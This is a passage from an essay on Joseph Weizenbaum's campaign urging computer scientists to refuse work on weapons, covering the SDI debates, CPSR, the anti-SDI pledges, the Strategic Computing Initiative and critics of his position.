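Cohen and Seitz saw their job more narrowly. In *Star Wars Software*, they answered critics of their panel's report by saying, "It was not our charter to propose national policy." This was instrumental reason in Weizenbaum's sense, but it did little harm here because many other people were asking whether the shield was a good idea.

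McCarthy answered the moral objection by arguing that moral progress is very slow. He wrote that almost the only moral problems people had even partly solved were ones they had partly turned into technological problems, and he gave contraception as an example. He thought the balance of terror was bad and that even partial protection from it would be good.

The example counters the view that technology never helps with moral problems. It is weaker support for SDI, which, unlike contraception, gives a rival a reason to build more missiles. Weizenbaum's phrase does not specify what a moral solution would be. The physicist Richard Garwin offered a concrete alternative at Stanford, a negotiated cut to 1,000 warheads on each side. The two powers later agreed to deep cuts without a working shield. Some of Reagan's supporters give SDI part of the credit for the end of the Cold War, arguing that the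 Soviet Union damaged itself by trying to respond. If they are right, the programme did not have to work to achieve something important, and the debate at MIT could not have settled whether it was worthwhile.

Weizenbaum also seems to have argued that an enemy could get around the shield. John Shore replied in Neumann's forum that police officers should wear bulletproof vests even though a criminal might stab them from behind. Shore thought Weizenbaum was probably right about an enemy who wanted to explode only a few bombs, since going around the shield would be easier and cheaper than going through it. But he thought the argument was probably wrong for a massive attack if the shield worked, which he doubted.

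The United States never built SDI. Its successor, Golden Dome, was going ahead in November 2026 with money the government had already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes a first phase focused on deterring a strike on American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state.

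### CPSR and Weizenbaum's part in it

CPSR began in 1981 as an electronic mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould were among the organizers. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist known for early work on language-understanding programs, was a founding member and later national president. According to the IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd*, the members worried about nuclear weapons, SDI and the Pentagon's growing role in computer science. They also criticized the Strategic Computing Initiative, a separate Pentagon programme to build military systems with AI.

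CPSR's work on SDI was mostly public education. It distributed a video of the MIT debate, which lecturers were still using years later. In 1986 its newsletter published an article by Parnas on why he would not work on the project. In 1988 a CPSR study group published an appraisal of the National Test Bed, the network on which the SDI office planned to simulate battles. The test bed was a sensible target because simulation was the main answer SDI's supporters had to the problem of testing.

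Weizenbaum is sometimes called a co-founder of CPSR, but this appears to be a mistake. After he died in 2008, a reader questioned the claim in a comment on *Joseph Weizenbaum, 85*, a notice on the blog Grand Text Auto. Another commenter, who had repeated the claim elsewhere, replied that he had taken it from an obituary in the trade paper EE Times, which seemed to be wrong. Weizenbaum was a founding member of FIfF, a German association with similar aims, which may have added to the confusion.

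Weizenbaum's connection with CPSR was as a speaker and an honoured ally. In 1988 he received its Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility, and Winograd gave the award speech. CPSR had created the prize the year before and given it first to Parnas. It was named after the mathematician whose warning about machines Weizenbaum had borrowed in 1972. CPSR thus honoured both Parnas, who worked on weapons but rejected one project, and Weizenbaum, who wanted his colleagues to stop weapons work altogether.

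### The pledges and Ruina's objection

Other scientists argued against SDI and also refused its money. In late 1985 eight computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. They called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise" and wrote that a shield good enough to protect the population was not feasible, while a more limited one would speed up the arms race. They promised neither to seek nor to accept support from the SDI office and encouraged other scientists to join them.

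Similar petitions on other campuses merged into one. By October 1986, its organizers reported nearly 7,000 signatures from faculty members and graduate students, including almost 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. The pledge was narrower than anything Weizenbaum wanted, because a signer could go on taking money from every other part of the Pentagon. That probably helped it spread, since people like Parnas could agree with it too.

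Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had run ARPA in the early 1960s, thought the campaign was dangerous, though he was deeply concerned about SDI's goals. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he accepted that it was proper for professors to judge one another's research on its academic merit. He objected when they began to judge whether a colleague's cause was just and to press colleagues over whose money to take. He argued that even informal pressure of this kind could harm the university's intellectual climate.

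Ruina had reason to worry about younger researchers. An assistant professor might find it hard to turn down a petition from the people who would vote on his tenure, especially if most of them had signed it. But the pledge bound only its signers, and the Berkeley group gave reasons that colleagues could examine and reject. Scientists who may accept a sponsor's money must also be free to refuse it and explain why. Ruina's objection is strong against anyone who would deny a colleague a job or promotion for taking SDI money, but much weaker against someone who only signs a pledge. A large new military programme could also influence what people studied even without a petition, especially young researchers who needed grants.

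## The 1986 call to refuse weapons work

On 28 October 1983, seven months after Reagan's speech on missile defence, the Pentagon announced a separate programme in which it openly asked AI researchers for weapons. The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), managed by DARPA, was to spend about $600 million over five years. According to *Computing, research, and war*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the military did not tie its AI research funding to specific products until the 1980s.

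SCI had three military applications, one for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country, navigating by machine vision (software that interprets camera images). The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" that took spoken orders and prepared a fighter's weapons. The Navy would get a system to help commanders run a battle around an aircraft carrier. DARPA expected the Navy's system to need about 20,000 rules, when programs of this kind rarely had more than 1,000.

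### The quarrel over *The Fifth Generation*

Weizenbaum had already attacked the case for such a programme in The New York Review of Books, in an issue dated the day before the announcement. He was reviewing *The Fifth Generation*, by the science writer Pamela McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI companies. They wanted the United States to answer a Japanese plan for intelligent computers with an effort on the scale of the Moon landing. They promised reasons besides defence, but Weizenbaum found none in the forty pages that followed. He wrote that students at MIT and Stanford should know the "end use of their labor", which he thought would almost certainly be faster and more reliable ways to kill people.

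The letters that Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum exchanged in December were bad-tempered and hardly touched on weapons. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing," after the Spanish inquisitor, and mocked him for taking seriously their joke about a robot companion for the old. But they also made the good point that much of the world's wickedness depends on reading and writing, and nobody gives those up. Weizenbaum complained about their tone and missing references but did not answer this point. He could have said that schools do not teach reading in order to obtain a particular weapon, whereas SCI had published a list of the weapons it was meant to produce. That would have been a good answer about SCI, but not about AI research in general.

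In a 1985 article, "Computers in Uniform," Weizenbaum argued that SCI would also harm AI as a science. He distinguished research that tries to learn how people think ("theory mode") from research that only tries to make a machine do clever things ("performance mode"). Work on chess had begun in theory mode, but then programmers found tricks that won games and taught them nothing about how chess players think. He wrote that a sponsor that wants a weapon within ten years pushes the whole field into performance mode. He argued that SCI would also use up the field's scarcest resource, its people. A student with an unrelated topic might find the money for it but not a supervisor, because the whole laboratory would be busy with the military's projects.

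Weizenbaum exaggerated when he wrote that AI researchers no longer did any work in theory mode. Allen Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon was then developing Soar, partly with DARPA money, and Newell later offered the program as a theory of human thinking. The stronger point, about supervisors, gives even someone with no objection to weapons a reason to worry about SCI.

### "Not Without Us"

Weizenbaum made his fullest appeal on 17 July 1986, in a talk in German at Karlsruhe. He was speaking at the German computing society's conference on work and information technology, which also had speakers from Siemens and a nuclear research centre. The talk appeared in English as "Not Without Us," and *Computers and People* (1987) printed a shorter version under another title. The German text, which FIfF's journal reprinted as *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* (2021), has several passages that *Computers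 and People* left out.

Weizenbaum argued that nobody could develop modern weapons without computer professionals, and that the arms race could not advance any further if they refused. Those who worked on weapons therefore had little right, he said, to curse politicians for failing to bring peace. Even carrying a handsome poster at a demonstration could be a way of avoiding responsibility if the marcher's daily work made the weapons possible.

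The premise is true of new guided missiles, but the power it describes belongs to the whole profession, and a single programmer who resigned would have had almost none of it. Even a complete strike would have left the existing weapons in place, which in 1986 included more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

Weizenbaum then described a doctoral student's project in which a child of six or seven sits at a screen showing a kitten and a bear. She tells the computer that the bear should say thank you whenever someone gives him something. Then she tells the kitten to give her ball to her friend. The kitten throws the ball, and the bear thanks her. To do this, the system has to understand speech, turn the child's instruction into a program and fit that program into its own code.

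In Weizenbaum's "translation to reality," a fighter pilot's assistant reports a column of enemy tanks and asks for orders. The pilot tells it to destroy such things without bothering him, and the rockets launch. In both scenes, a person gives a spoken standing order and the machine changes its own program to follow it. The cockpit scene is a better example than the speech recognition research Weizenbaum had criticized in 1976, because this time DARPA had published a plan for such an assistant.

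He blamed the gap between the two scenes on euphemism. AI researchers talked easily of computers that see, understand and decide, and they became so absorbed in subproblems that the real problem looked like a harmless fairy tale. This distanced the student psychologically from the person a missile would one day set on fire, a young man much like himself, with parents and perhaps a girlfriend. Weizenbaum had described the same distance in bomber pilots.

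The charge of euphemism is unfair to this student. Weizenbaum granted that the student sincerely had children's games in mind, that SCI perhaps did not pay for his work, and that he might never have heard of SCI. The kitten was an honest example of what he wanted to build, but he lacked information about who else wanted it, and plainer language about computers would not have given him that.

### With one's own hands

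Weizenbaum's remedy was to keep asking what one's work was ultimately for, and whether one was content or ashamed to have contributed to it. As a harder test, he asked people to imagine doing the killing themselves. An American journalist had proposed that Israel shoot a number of its prisoners each day until hostages in Lebanon were freed. Weizenbaum said that anyone who suggests this should first ask whether he could look the men in the eye, choose the day's victims and shoot them himself. Likewise, a colleague whose computers helped design hydrogen bombs should imagine standing in Hiroshima in 1945 and inflicting the bomb's destruction on people with his own hands. If he could not do that, he had to stop the work.

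The test is good at exposing people who approve of killing only because others will do it out of sight. It is less reliable as a guide to right and wrong, because it also measures squeamishness. Someone who could never cut into a patient may still be right to make scalpels, and a cruel man would pass the test easily. It also confronts the person deciding with the victims but not with anyone the weapon might protect.

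Weizenbaum said that the military was not in itself an evil, and that as long as the world consisted of sovereign nations, a state needed one as a city needs a fire brigade. But he added that nobody wants a fire station on every corner, or a brigade that commits arson in the neighbouring villages as a sideline. He thought the world had reached that point, with more than half of its scientists and engineers working more or less directly for the military or for institutions it supported.

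This concession makes Weizenbaum's position more reasonable but his call to refuse less clear. If a country needs a military as a city needs a fire brigade, someone has to build its equipment. His case is then strongest against nuclear weapons, which he called machines for mass murder, and against the arms race as a whole. It is much weaker against a radar that warns a town of an air raid, for example, and he did not explain how a programmer should tell equipment for defense from equipment for attack.

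### Three excuses

The first excuse he considered was that a computer is only a tool, which people can use for good or evil. He had answered it more fully in 1985, when he told ben-Aaron that a helicopter can serve as a gunship or rescue people from a mountain pass. He argued that nobody could say how it would be used in an abstract, ideal society, but researchers live in an actual society, with a history and a government, and can see which uses its institutions pay for. This is a good reply, because a tool's possible uses need not be equally likely.

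The second excuse was that scientists cannot know how others will use their work. Engineers at the Draper Laboratory, next door to Weizenbaum's office, told him that their guidance systems could take men to the Moon and back and could also ensure that missiles aimed at Moscow hit Moscow. Weizenbaum answered that the military would take up every technical result it could use, and that anyone who thought a particular result was immune now had the burden of proving it.

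Not knowing how their work would be used is a poor excuse for missile engineers, who knew what their employer made. For other researchers, Weizenbaum's answer is too broad to show which projects to avoid. If armies will use every result they can, they will also use better batteries, bandages and weather forecasts. In 1985 he had also claimed that the great inventions of the past fifty years, including the laser, served mainly military purposes, but by then lasers were already reading discs in home music players and barcodes in supermarkets. A researcher needs to know how much a result would add to a weapon and how much good it would do elsewhere, and Weizenbaum offered no way to estimate either.

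Weizenbaum had called the third excuse, that someone else will do the work anyway, immoral as early as 1972. At Karlsruhe he said that it could justify any crime, such as robbing a drunk because the next passerby would do it. The example shows that the excuse cannot make a wrong act right. But unlike robbing a drunk, which is wrong whatever anyone else does, teaching a computer to obey a child is wrong, if at all, only because of its possible consequences. If the same weapon would appear on the same day without the student's work, his refusal would not save anyone, though it would keep his conscience clear.

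In the 1985 interview Weizenbaum had also addressed the hope that SCI would have useful by-products. A colleague in his laboratory had suggested in print that it might lead to television sets that changed channels on spoken command. Weizenbaum compared this with asking doctors to work on germ warfare because it might produce antitoxins. He thought most would refuse and say that people who wanted antitoxins should let doctors work on antitoxins.

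Weizenbaum's argument about by-products is hard to fault, since a country that wants better televisions can pay for them directly. But his picture of the medical profession is too kind. From 1943, physicians and biologists helped to run an American germ weapons programme. Many of their colleagues would no doubt have refused, but the programme found the staff it needed and continued until President Nixon ended it in 1969.

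### What he counted as success

Weizenbaum expected his listeners to say that refusal would achieve nothing unless everyone joined in. He called the belief that individuals are powerless the most widespread mental illness of the time and a self-fulfilling delusion. He would have counted a strike by scientists as a success, but his standards were more modest. He said courage is as infectious as fear, and he wanted to encourage people who already agreed with him and take courage from them. He also wanted to wake up students and colleagues, and to help start a debate and make it respectable.

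He could hope to meet these standards. In 1987 two computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, taught a course on military computing, which they describe in *Computing, research, and war*. One student wrote afterwards that they would have to think seriously about "what I am willing and not willing to do." Weizenbaum wanted this kind of result, although the teachers said the course came from their own worries about military technology and did not credit him.

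Weizenbaum compared his larger goals, which included ridding the world of nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations, to the abolition of American slavery. He said abolition had seemed impossible 150 years earlier, when only a few dreamers in Massachusetts believed in it. The comparison supports his point that a small group can change what people think possible, but it does not support refusal as the means, since slavery in the United States ended through a civil war and a constitutional amendment. Government action also eliminated the Pershing and ground-launched cruise missiles he spoke of at Karlsruhe, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy in a treaty signed in December 1987.

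Weizenbaum found his most receptive audience in Germany. He lectured at the founding of Hamburg's computer science institute in 1971, and Oberquelle (2003), in *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum*, credits him with a lasting influence on its curriculum, which covered the social effects of computing from the start. In the same volume, the computer scientist Christiane Floyd recalls that military technology was one of four main concerns in the German debate, and that Weizenbaum became a mentor to many of its participants around 1980. The association FIfF began in Bonn on 2 June 1984. According to a newspaper report from that week, reprinted in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Editorial* (2024), its aims included informing the public about links between government computing programmes and weapons, and working out alternatives to military research. FIfF is still active, and its fortieth-anniversary memorandum,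 *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, calls the connection between computing and armaments a central theme of its work.

### Which research should stop?

In autumn 1986 Weizenbaum gave two public lectures at the University of Waterloo in Canada, one titled "The Arms Race, Without Us." A listener who summarized the lectures online wrote that they had never seen an audience squirm so much. According to this summary, Weizenbaum did not expect all research to end if people followed their consciences, but he would accept that outcome.

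Several listeners asked him which work they should abandon. One complained afterwards that he had hinted at immorality all evening and then, when pressed, talked of grey areas and the need for miracles. He discussed only two concrete cases: machine vision and systems, like the student's, that program themselves from spoken or written instructions. He kept saying that computer scientists should examine the morality of their own work. This fits his belief that nobody needs experts to guide their conscience, but the listeners had a fair complaint, because he wanted the whole profession to refuse, and its members could not do that together without roughly agreeing on which work to refuse.

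Weizenbaum was surest about machine vision. At Karlsruhe he had said that progress in it would "with absolute certainty" help to steer missiles more precisely to their targets. A reader of the online summary replied that the danger lay in the application, not the device, and that banning machine vision would be like banning automatic transmissions because tanks use them. Weizenbaum's answer to the "only a tool" excuse partly addresses this objection. Drivers wanted automatic transmissions regardless of what the Army did, while in 1986 a self-driving military vehicle was one of the main reasons for spending public money on machine vision.

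Weizenbaum was right about the military uses of machine vision. In 2025 Ukrainian drones used it to stay on a target after jamming had cut the link to their pilots, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an American system that began as a project to recognize objects in drone video, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But machine vision also helps doctors find tumours, and Weizenbaum himself mentioned healing as a possible use in 1985, so his correct forecast about weapons does not settle whether researchers should have refused to work on it.

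The online argument continued into late November. Tom Blenko doubted that anyone could weigh the possible good and bad applications of research, and asked why technologists should be competent to judge them. William Clinger answered that citizens of a democracy are already expected to judge their leaders' moral choices, so they must be considered capable of making their own. Miya (1986) quoted them both in the post *Re* and added a warning from biology. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California had agreed to restrict some experiments with recombinant DNA, and many of them later felt they had held back their own field.

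Clinger's reply answers Blenko's second question but not his more serious doubt about forecasting. Asilomar is also a less discouraging precedent than Eugene Miya suggests. The biologists had a danger in the laboratory to assess, published rules, and relaxed them when the danger proved smaller than they had feared. Weizenbaum's listeners were asking for a similar approach, but he had none to offer.

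### Those who believed in deterrence

Some AI researchers thought weapons work was the responsible choice. This argument had come up in 1983 at an international AI conference in Karlsruhe, where protesters objected to a missile company's exhibit and the organizers held a public meeting. Bernard Meltzer described the meeting in a letter to *AI Magazine*. A distinguished scholar argued that people showed a full sense of social responsibility if they supported Western arms policy because they believed one-sided nuclear disarmament would destroy their countries. Meltzer, who opposed the arms race, answered that by this standard Hitler was responsible too, since he sincerely believed his enemies would destroy Germany.

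Meltzer's answer shows that sincerity is not enough, but not that the belief in deterrence was false. Weizenbaum said that if his imaginary colleague thought only something as terrible as Hiroshima could keep the peace, "then we can discuss that," but he did not go on to discuss it. His talk therefore had little to offer someone who built missiles in the belief that their existence prevented their use. Such a person could fail the Hiroshima test and keep building missiles because they hated the thought of nuclear war as much as Weizenbaum did.

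Weizenbaum began a better argument but did not develop it in "Computers in Uniform," where he called the cruise and Pershing missiles the most destabilizing weapons. A missile accurate enough to destroy an enemy's missiles or command posts gives the enemy a reason to fire first in a crisis. Someone who believed in deterrence could refuse to improve missile guidance on those grounds and still support keeping a nuclear force. The argument applies better to the Pershing, which could arrive within minutes, than to the slow cruise missile.

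### Responsibility without refusal

Other computer scientists shared his worries but not his conclusion. *Computing, research, and war* argues that computer professionals' power gives them duties to society, but that these duties do not require them to refuse military money or jobs, although some people are justified in doing so. It says they should openly examine and debate their field's ties to the military. Weizenbaum seems to have written no reply. His 1985 argument still applies, because if everyone in a laboratory accepts SCI grants, no one will be free to supervise other work, however thoughtful they are.

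Nathaniel Borenstein, a pacifist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, went further and advised the military himself. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989) recounts going to Bavaria in 1987 to join a NATO working group on command systems. The group considered letting operators train on the computers that controlled real weapons, and Borenstein feared that someone would mistake a real launch screen for an exercise. When a civilian dismissed one of his worries as too improbable to discuss, the officers took Borenstein's side. The group recommended avoiding such training altogether in some settings. If he had refused on principle to take part, perhaps nobody would have raised the danger.

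The same meeting gave Borenstein evidence for Weizenbaum's view of military money. He thought most of the AI researchers there knew their programs might never be safe enough for this use. But they depended on military grants, and the final report described AI as not "yet" ready and recommended that NATO keep paying for research on it.
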